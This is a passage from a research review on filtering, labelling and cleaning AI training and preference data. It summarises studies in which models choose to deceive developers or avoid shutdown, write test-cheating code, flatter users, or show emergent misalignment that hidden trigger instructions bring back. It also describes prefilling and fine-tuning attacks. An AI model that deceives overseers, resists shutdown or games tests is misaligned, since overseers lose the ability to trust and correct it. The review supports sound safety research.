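Training the model on only the safest text made it five percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests than training it on everything. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Rewriting lowered the compliance rate by 10.2 points, and refusals lowered it by another 8.5. Moral education lowered it by only 2.1 points, or 5.1 using the figure in the paper's text, although Maini and colleagues describe it as the largest gain.

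The table doesn't isolate the effect of preserving flagged information, because a refusal dialogue keeps the topic of a harmful page but also shows the model exactly the behaviour that the test measures. The experiment doesn't show whether deleting every harmful page and writing such dialogues from scratch would work less well.

### What the warning tag adds

The full recipe also includes the warning tag that Maini and colleagues scattered through harmful passages. Tagging 5% of positions worked better than 3% or 10%. The model learns to predict the tag around harmful text, and a method called SafeBeam uses those predictions when the model generates text.

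SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations of the answer at once. At each step, it calculates the probability that each candidate's next token would be the warning tag. To steer the model away from harmful text, it discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities, then keeps the most fluent of the rest.

In the last step in the table, the tag and SafeBeam together lower the rate from 23.0% to about 8%. This drop of about 15 percentage points is nearly as large as the 16-point drop from replacing the raw text with the safest text, rewrites, refusals and moral education. No model in the table was trained only on tagged raw text, so the results don't isolate the effect of labelling.

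The team also tried introducing the tag only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining. The attack success rate was about 30%, which they compare with about 8% for tags in pretraining. But 8% is also the result of the full recipe, so the recipe's rewrites and refusals may explain part of the difference.

Sam and colleagues used the same datasets to test when these measures should begin. They trained three models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewrites, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training and using only safe text before that. They trained a fourth model only on safe text. With ordinary decoding, the base models that started the measures at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% worked best. Simple classifiers could also separate safe from harmful text more easily inside models that had started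 earlier, especially when the data included tags.

The average score on seven tests of general ability barely differed, at 37.2% for the earliest start and 36.1% for safe text only. But on TriviaQA, the general knowledge test among them, the scores were 12.7% and 6.0% respectively. Deletion may have removed facts that the rewrites preserved, or the rewriter, a larger model trained on far more text, may have added facts of its own. All five people behind this study also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, so it does not independently confirm that paper's finding that safe text alone is not enough.

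### Labels before the text

Other research on pretraining labels aims to make models learn faster, but it is also relevant to the design of safety labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's source web address before its text and excluded the address from the loss. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as a standard model trained on 240 billion.

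A model can come to depend on such labels. One trained with a web address on every document scored 28.8% on a science test given without addresses, compared with 42.7% for a model trained normally. The team therefore left addresses out of the last 10% of training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels on artificial languages were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. This could matter for chatbots, since many questions to them are short and carry no label.

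The amount of detail in a label also matters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up learning, but broad topics and quality scores did not. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the same quality score. A three-level version placed before the text didn't help, but a version in tenths of a point let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match a standard model trained on 100 billion.

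The three-level score did help when Fan and colleagues put it after the text and trained the model to predict it, saving about 20% of the tokens. A safety label with only two values, "good" and "bad", is even coarser, so it probably won't speed up learning when it comes before the text. A label in that position is meant to control what the model writes, whereas predicting one after the text trains the model to judge what it has just read.

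### Verdicts after each passage

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this exercise a regular part of pretraining. They split documents into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small version of Qwen3Guard judge each one. They inserted "safe" after each passage judged safe. If a passage was judged unsafe, they inserted "unsafe", the type of harm and an end-of-text marker after it. The model being pretrained therefore learns to check its own writing at regular intervals and to stop if it has become harmful.

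They argue that a model can learn harmful behaviour from harmless text, and they built an artificial world of drugs and outcomes to demonstrate it. In this world, saying that drug B causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming drug B as a way to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The training data also include safe examples that name a drug for producing a good outcome, such as lower blood pressure. A model can combine the two kinds of safe text to name a drug that would injure someone.

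The table shows how often small models did so under two attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues it. The other attack is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Treatment of the training text | Prefilling | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
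| Delete every mention of a dangerous outcome | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Delete the harmful statements and add verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Deleting every dangerous outcome stopped the attacks but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, compared with 75.0% when verdicts were used. Rewriting did worse than deletion here but better in *Safety Pretraining*. One likely reason is that the artificial world consists of simple links between drugs and outcomes, so a warning that repeats a link still teaches it. Rewriting a web page may remove the dangerous detail.

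The team then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real educational web text. The model trained on the verdicts from the start recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on them only after pretraining. It also raised more false alarms, with a precision of 94.9% compared with 97.8%. It resisted prefilling and automatically optimised prompts better than the published model from *Safety Pretraining*.

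Li, Tang and colleagues think the random position of the warning tag weakens that model, because the tag may appear before the content it is meant to mark. After they fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, attacks on it succeeded more than 75% of the time. SafeBeam lowered this only to somewhat above 60%.

### Adding good examples

A developer can also leave flagged text in place without a label and outweigh it with other text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with text about AI. Novels, news and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them might learn that AIs behave this way. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

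The team used a word list to flag documents that discussed AI or portrayed other non-human minds negatively, which made up 9.3% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. For one model, they deleted the flagged documents and repeated some of the others to fill the gap. They trained another model on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The team had written synthetic documents for the scenarios in the first column but not for those in the second.

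| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text deleted | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |

Deletion reduced misaligned choices by about a third in the first column and nearly half in the second. The good examples helped much more, and deleting the AI text as well made little further difference. A developer who relies on good examples instead of deletion doesn't have to try to find every unwanted document, and the model keeps what it learned from the text about AI. Tice and colleagues report that average ability fell by no more than four percentage points.

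The advantage persisted after later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. After the same training, the model with added bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later, as Li, Chen and colleagues found with posts from 4chan.

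These results concern a model's choice between two written options, which may not predict what it does as an agent. They also measure a tendency rather than knowledge, and an extra million documents about responsible chemists would not make a model forget a recipe for nerve gas.

### What remains in the model

Labelling doesn't remove knowledge from a model either, an objection Chen and colleagues raised about weapons knowledge. In the formula above, π(x | bad) remains in the weights. The low toxicity score in Korbak's experiment measures only what the model writes after the good token, not the knowledge it retains.

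Users may also ask for the bad kind of text directly by entering its token. Gao and colleagues found that putting Wikipedia's address before the model's text made its output several times less toxic. Putting 4chan's address before a set of common-sense questions lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 53.6%, while the address of a trivia site raised it to 60.9%. The address of an invented quiz site also improved results. A company that runs its own model can insert the good token itself and block users from entering the bad one, but it can't do this after publishing the weights.

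Li, Tang and colleagues measured how much their protection depends on such control. Their main tests assumed that the company manages any fine-tuning, mixes about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and makes the model begin each answer with a safety check. The attack success rate was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without these conditions, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%, respectively. Deleting risky biology text, by contrast, left O'Brien's models resistant through about 10,000 steps of hostile training, with no help from the company.

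A model trained on labelled text also learns the filter's mistakes. In the earlier example of 100,000 documents, the filter flagged 5,850, of which 4,950 were harmless. If a developer labels those documents "bad" instead of deleting them, about 85% of the examples from which the model learns that label are harmless. Topic B makes up 10% of the whole dataset but 25% of the text labelled bad. It makes up 9.05% of the text labelled good, the same share it has after deletion. A model that writes only after the good token will therefore tend to underrepresent topic B as much as a model trained on the filtered text. But the conditional model was also trained on the flagged documents, so a developer who discovers the error may be able to recover what they taught.

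Such errors could be more visible to users if the verdict ends the text. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Qwen3Guard flagged sampled sentences mentioning transgender people far more often than those mentioning cisgender people. If the small version behaves similarly, a model trained on its verdicts may learn to break off more often when it writes about transgender people. Rathi and Radford could partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for deletion, but lowering the threshold for labeling would label even more harmless text "bad".

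How well these results apply to current models is also uncertain. Korbak's models were trained on 3.32 billion tokens and the largest in *Alignment Pretraining* on about 550 billion, while Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion. Li, Tang and colleagues found that verdicts in pretraining still helped at four billion parameters, the largest size they tested. But when verdicts were added only after pretraining, recognition of unsafe text improved quickly with model size, so the advantage of labelling the whole dataset may shrink. The team suggests that larger models may need verdicts only in a later part of pretraining, which would also reduce the cost of labelling.

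## Cleaning preference and fine-tuning data

Developers also filter the smaller datasets they use after pretraining, which record people's choices between two answers or give sample answers for the model to imitate. They screen this data for mistakes as well as harm. But a choice that looks like a mistake may be an honest opinion, and a sample answer with one serious flaw may be good in every other way.

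### How votes become rewards

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The most common way to train one, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal reward scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The gap between two scores is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that people choose the first answer over the second. If people choose one kind of answer over another 60% of the time, training brings the gap to 0.41. Cleaning that changes these proportions also changes the rewards.

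Several people often judge the same pair of responses, and the developer has to decide how to record their votes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes hard labels, which reduce the votes to a single verdict, from soft labels, which keep their distribution. Most developers use hard labels, usually the majority's choice. They may also drop pairs on which people disagreed, flip labels that look wrong, remove unsafe prompts, or exclude annotators who often differ from the rest. The finished dataset shows none of this unless the developer documents it.

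### What happens to a divided vote

Suppose every pair contrasts a short, direct answer (style X) with a longer, more cautious one (style Y). Five people judge each pair, and each independently prefers X with probability 0.6. The developer keeps only the unanimous pairs because they seem the most reliable.

- all five choose X: 0.6⁵ = 0.0778
- all five choose Y: 0.4⁵ = 0.0102
- unanimous pairs: 0.0778 + 0.0102 = 0.0880

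The filter discards 91.2% of the pairs, and X wins 88.4% of the rest. The log-odds rise fivefold, from 0.41 to 2.03, because requiring five matching votes raises both probabilities to the fifth power. The reward model therefore learns that nearly everyone prefers X, although opinion was split. Majority voting has a milder effect because it keeps every pair, but X still wins 68.3% of them, which gives log-odds of 0.77. Recording all five votes keeps the log-odds at 0.41.

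X gets the higher reward in every case, but the size of its lead also affects how often the trained model uses it. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the main model for moving away from its starting point. If that penalty has a weight of 1 and the model begins by using each style half the time, then after full training it will use X in 60% of its answers if X's lead is 0.41, and in 88.4% if the lead is 2.03.

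The example assumes that every pair divides people the same way, that the answers differ only in style, and that the reward model has enough data to match the proportions exactly. It also assumes that the five votes on a pair are independent. If all five people agreed on every pair, preferring X in 60% of pairs and Y in the other 40%, the filter would delete nothing and X would still win 60% of pairs.

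Real datasets mix divided pairs with clearer ones. Suppose half the pairs are like those above, and in the other half each person picks the better answer with probability 0.95. Requiring unanimity keeps 8.8% of the divided pairs and 77.4% of the clearer ones, so divided pairs fall from half the dataset to about a tenth. Someone who receives only the cleaned dataset can't tell how often people disagreed.

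### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Deleting the votes for Y would be an improvement if the people who cast them had misread the question. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how often disagreement comes from mistakes, using MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs judged by four people each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs judged by three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

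The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. Some had more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |

The errors in the table are faults in the answers, which some annotators may have missed and others may have thought unimportant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The percentages are approximate, because the researchers agreed only moderately when classifying the same examples (a kappa of about 0.6). But the percentages suggest that filtering for agreement between annotators will mostly remove differences of opinion, including some about how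 cautious a model should be.

HelpSteer2's original release contained about 10,000 pairs because its creators had excluded pairs with high disagreement, and it gave only combined scores. The researchers could study the disagreements because the creators of both datasets had kept the individual votes and then helped to publish them.

Whether a dissenting vote is a mistake also depends on why the developer asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, and having some authority over what the model should do. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement, a vote that contradicts the instructions is an error. If they have authority of their own, a minority vote is still legitimate, and the developer needs a reason to delete it. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate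 dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

Keeping every vote helps little if the reward model can't represent disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on all the individual votes, its score gaps were no better than chance at identifying pairs that people had sharply disagreed on. A single score can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of people love and half hate.

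The researchers therefore trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each answer, with a higher variance for answers that divide people. On MultiPref, these models predicted individual choices as accurately as the standard model (66%). Their score for detecting divided pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.62, which is still far from reliable on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An earlier paper explains what the standard method does with divided opinions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator was. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

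BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a over b)

The rule counts how often people prefer an answer, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. Showing it adds 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of users would vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, so even a complete record of votes omits information that ratings might capture.

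They tested their own distributional method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the more harmless answer in the other. Training on both halves together hides which criterion each annotator used. The researchers then gave each reward model jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer.

| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
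|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Without this step, the distributional model did worse than the standard one. The table shows which answers the reward models scored higher, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with these models.

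The first row also suggests that a developer who deletes every comparison involving a harmful request might lose the examples a reward model needs to learn that people reject dangerous answers. The reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer about twice as often as the one trained on both halves.

### Modelling each annotator

A developer can also record who cast each vote and model the annotators separately. One simple method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives each annotator k a reliability parameter βₖ:

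P(k prefers A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−βₖ(r_A − r_B))

An annotator who votes at random gets a reliability score βₖ near zero, and so does one with firm but unusual tastes that match the majority's on only half the pairs. A developer who excludes annotators with low scores will remove both. Richer models give each group its own rewards. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), training a separate model for every person is infeasible because each provides too few votes, so researchers describe people by their position in a small shared space of preferences.

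Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of people who do. This method doesn't need names or groups. In the earlier example, three of five models would prefer X and two would prefer Y. The researchers prove that a small set of models can accurately represent a wide range of opinion.

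Tests on text classification have produced mixed results. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments with an unstated part. Recall on the implicit cases, which annotators disputed most, rose from 0.608 to 0.706 with soft labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

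But *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found no significant benefit from soft labels on disputed posts in a hate-speech dataset. Modelling each annotator separately did even worse on these posts, possibly because the method averaged the predictions at the end, which cancelled out the minority views it had learned. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that, for sexism in Arabic comments, these methods changed which comments the model and the annotators agreed on more than how closely they agreed overall. A developer can try a better method later only if they have kept the individual votes as well as the majority verdict.

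### The case for cleaning

Preference data contain many real mistakes, and removing them can help. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets. The most consistent method scored each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them gave the higher score to the answer that the annotators had rejected.

They also compared cleaning with an algorithm that models the noise. The usual algorithm was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. A variant called rDPO assumes that a share ε of the labels are wrong and replaces the ordinary loss for a pair, ℓ, with

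[(1 − ε) ℓ(recorded label) − ε ℓ(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

If mistakes occur at random at that rate, this equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. The table shows the scores a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
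| DPO, all pairs | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, suspect pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| DPO, suspect labels flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| rDPO, all pairs | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, suspect pairs removed | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Removing suspect pairs helped on all four datasets, even when the algorithm already allowed for noise. Modelling the noise without cleaning scored below ordinary DPO, but this poor result applies to one algorithm, not to noise modelling in general. Removal sometimes did harm with other algorithms. With CPO, it lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31.

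Flipping labels did worse than removing pairs because many suspect pairs had problems that a new label can't fix. Yeh and Li inspected 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. In other datasets, both answers were sometimes harmful. A single language model acting as judge must pick one, so it keeps about half of these pairs by chance. Six reward models tend to split their votes on them, which makes removal more likely.

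Other studies report success with flipping labels. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped labels that contradicted the predictions of a reward model trained on the same data, about 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of summaries. Models trained on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals, though the study did not compare flipping with removal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to flip, and checked samples of both against human judgement. Agreement was high, and small reward models trained on the resulting data outperformed much larger ones.

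These results don't show how many honest opinions the cleaners removed. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure the cleaners' false positives or recall without a set of known correct labels. The scores in the table also come from a reward model, which may favor the same responses as the six reward models used for cleaning. If it does, deleting minority preferences would raise a cleaner's score.

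Many studies of noise have a related limitation, because they create the noise by flipping labels at random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, flips 20% or 40% of labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which also flips labels at random, a standard noise correction raised the share of variation a reward model explained from 64.2% to 66.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The correction suits this test because every flipped label is certainly a mistake.

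The same correction can erase a real difference of opinion. Suppose a developer treats the 40% of votes for Y in the earlier example as mistakes and sets ε to 0.4. The corrected share for X is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.8) = 1, so everyone appears to prefer X. This distorts the data more than the unanimity filter did, even though the developer deleted no votes.

Clear safety judgements may need less cleaning than matters of taste. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models kept safety scores of at least 0.74 out of 1 under every type of noise tested except completely random labels. Disputed examples may also be worth deleting from tests rather than from training data. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark, and found 21 where people disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse. The language model grading the benchmark rated the compliant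 answer higher every time, which penalised cautious chatbots.

### Keeping a flawed example and explaining the flaw

Fine-tuning examples can be flawed in one respect and useful in others. For instance, deleting a well-documented but insecure program also removes a good example of documentation. Two teams independently tested an alternative in papers that are both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The method gives each flawed example an instruction that explicitly asks for the flaw, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The instruction resembles the good and bad tokens of conditional pretraining, but describes the flaw in ordinary language.

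In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the flaw less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The loss, −log p, is 4.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so training creates far less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Instructions that did not describe the flaw had little effect.

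Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four kinds of flaw. In one experiment, every training example was a program that cheated by producing the right output only for the test shown in the question, so deleting the flawed examples would have left nothing to train on. With two of the four instructions tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. The method also reduced flattery in a maths task and harassment in replies to Reddit posts.

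Inoculation requires the developer to know about the flaw in advance and find wording that works. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced flattery, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. In two of the six models tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to produce the flaw when asked to.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) compared the method directly with deletion. In each of its six datasets, 95% of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as correct technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. A model trained only on the clean 5% learned much less of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples to make up for the deleted text helped, but in some cases the model then produced many unusable answers.

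Adding the instruction to every example also had drawbacks. The unwanted trait still appeared under unrelated prompts, and the model could learn less of the wanted one. The best treatment combined the two approaches, adding the instruction to the flawed examples and showing the clean ones more often under varied ordinary prompts. This kept nearly as much of the wanted trait as training on a fully clean dataset of the same size, but the unwanted trait still appeared somewhat more often. A developer who can replace every flawed example with a good one therefore has little need for inoculation.

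Treating a flawed example as clean made the unwanted trait appear much more often, while adding the inoculation instruction to a clean example did little harm. Deletion loses a clean example with every false positive, but with inoculation a developer can set a low threshold for flagging and still train on nearly everything.

### When the instruction becomes a trigger

The flaw remains in an inoculated model and can resurface. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They used data that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

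Inoculation prevented this misbehaviour in standard tests on three datasets. But the misbehaviour reappeared when the researchers restored the instruction, and sometimes when they used a harmless instruction of similar form or one with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that telling an inoculated model to write secure code could set off misbehaviour. The problem shrank but remained when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. This matters because, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models.

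Later studies found the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the instruction used an invented word, and every prompt containing that word increased misbehaviour. Negating the instruction often didn't prevent this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brought the behaviour back more strongly when the model's internal activity was closer to its activity under the original instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did, so a developer can't rely on a list of forbidden phrases.

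Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced the risk by adding a password to the instruction during training. The model then showed the unwanted trait mainly when both the instruction and the password were present, and a company could strip the password from users' requests. Like the use of the bad token in conditional training, this protection depends on the company controlling access to the model.

A filter that misses a few flawed examples may produce a model that passes the usual tests but fails in situations that resemble the examples the filter missed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions, but in 22.3% when the prompt asked it to format its answer as Python code. Some misbehaviour remained even when only 5% of the training examples were insecure.

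### Traits that no single example shows

Filters that judge one example at a time can also miss a pattern spread across a dataset. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text from biased source models. Every example had passed a keyword filter and a language model's check for even indirect references to the group concerned.

The trained models still became more biased. The researchers measured this with questions whose only correct answer is that there isn't enough information, such as who probably planted a bomb. The bias score combines how often a model fails to give that answer with how strongly its other answers follow the stereotype. After training on creative writing, the score rose by an average of 25.2 points for a Llama model, 19.5 for a Mistral model and 16.4 for an OLMo model, based on the highest value each reached during training.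 Training on computer code raised it by an average of 7.9 points, and training on mathematics had no meaningful effect. General ability barely changed, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem.

A bias too small to detect in any single text can still be detectable across a dataset. Suppose it shifts some property of each text by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Across 3,700 texts, the average would lie 0.05 × √3,700 ≈ 3 standard errors from the value expected without bias. Deleting or labelling suspicious examples would not help, because no example is suspicious on its own.

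Cho and colleagues tried scoring whole datasets. They measured how much a statement of the suspected stereotype raised the probability a model gave to the texts, and compared this with the effect of 20 neutral statements. The score flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six of the datasets that were biased against Muslims, but only one of the six with a gender bias. The method also requires the developer to know which bias to look for and to have a suitable model for comparison.

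The problem extends beyond social stereotypes. According to Cho and colleagues, earlier work by Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that even sequences of numbers can pass traits from one model to another. Cho's team calls for better records of which model produced a dataset. Developers could use these records to spot a risk they can't see in the text itself.

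## Whether a language model notices missing text

Trained models also read filtered text when they answer questions, summarise documents or check other models' work. Silent removal would matter less if a model could tell that something was missing, because it could then ask for the rest or warn that its answer was uncertain. Experiments with deleted text suggest that models often can't tell and usually answer anyway.

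### Finding deleted lines

In the simplest test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), models received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code. A short program could solve the task by comparing the two versions.

The researchers scored the lists by F1 because a model could get perfect recall by copying the whole original. If a tenth of the lines were missing, copying everything would give a precision of 10% and an F1 of 18%.

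Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on scored highest of the 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier. It averaged 71.2%, with 95.4% on numbers, 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on code. No model exceeded 40% on code. In the two models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning improved the results by only 7.9% and added about 8,000 reasoning tokens for an average input of 5,000 tokens.

Models were much better at finding inserted text than at finding deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter at the same rate, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores for finding deletions were on average 56.9% lower.

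Deletions were also harder to find when there were fewer of them, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues suspect that a model can copy out a long run of missing lines without interruption, but has to stop and start again when the gaps are scattered. Safety filters that remove uncommon content will mostly leave scattered gaps, so their deletions are probably harder to find too.

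### Attention and gaps

Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which most language models pass information between tokens. At each position the model computes a query q, and every token i that it can attend to supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight given to token i is

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the number of dimensions in a key. The result is the weighted sum of the values, Σ aᵢvᵢ. Both sums run only over tokens that are in the text. A deleted line has no key for a query to match, and because the weights always add up to 1, they all go to what remains. In the forum thread described earlier, a model reading the warning in the seventh post can attend to the first five posts, but no token marks the place where the sixth used to be.

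A placeholder provides such a token. Fu and colleagues tested two placeholders, a row of ten underscores and the marker "missing line". The table gives average F1 scores.

| Model | No placeholder | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |

The two kinds of placeholder improved scores by an average of 35.7% relative to the score without a placeholder. Every model did better with the marker whose wording showed what it stood for than with the underscores.

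These results fit the attention explanation, which Fu and colleagues present as a hypothesis, but they don't establish it. A placeholder would make the task easier for almost any reader, however it processed text, because it shows where to look and how many lines to find. A model can also sometimes detect a gap without a key for the missing item. In a sequence that rises by four, for example, 117 followed by 125 shows that 121 is missing.

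### Results since 2025

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) repeated AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4, a successor to one of the best models in the original test. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, which is another reason to doubt that attention makes gaps invisible.

In the first full run, the combined scores for all three kinds of document were 58.6% with one set of prompts and 71.3% with another. They rose to 91.6% and 96.1% after the team split the job into smaller chunks and reran the faulty ones.

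Code remained difficult, with scores of 23.4% and 44.7%, although the model found more than 92% of the deleted lines with either set of prompts. It also listed many lines that had not been deleted, naming an average of 13 or 26 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. The better prompts told it to look only at changed lines.

Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model. In June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still held the top places on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the current generation of models.

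*MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a newer study, tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 452 images with an essential part missing. When asked about that part, the models correctly answered that it was not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, compared with 97.6% for human annotators. When wrong, every model described the missing part as clearly visible more often than as hard to see. Each question named the part to look for. The models may have answered from what such objects normally look like, which would be a different weakness from the one Fu and colleagues propose.

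### Missing facts in clinical notes

Outside a benchmark, a reader rarely has the original and the edited copy side by side. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a more realistic case. AI scribes draft a clinician's notes from a recorded consultation, and a second language model, called a judge, checks each note against the transcript for problems.

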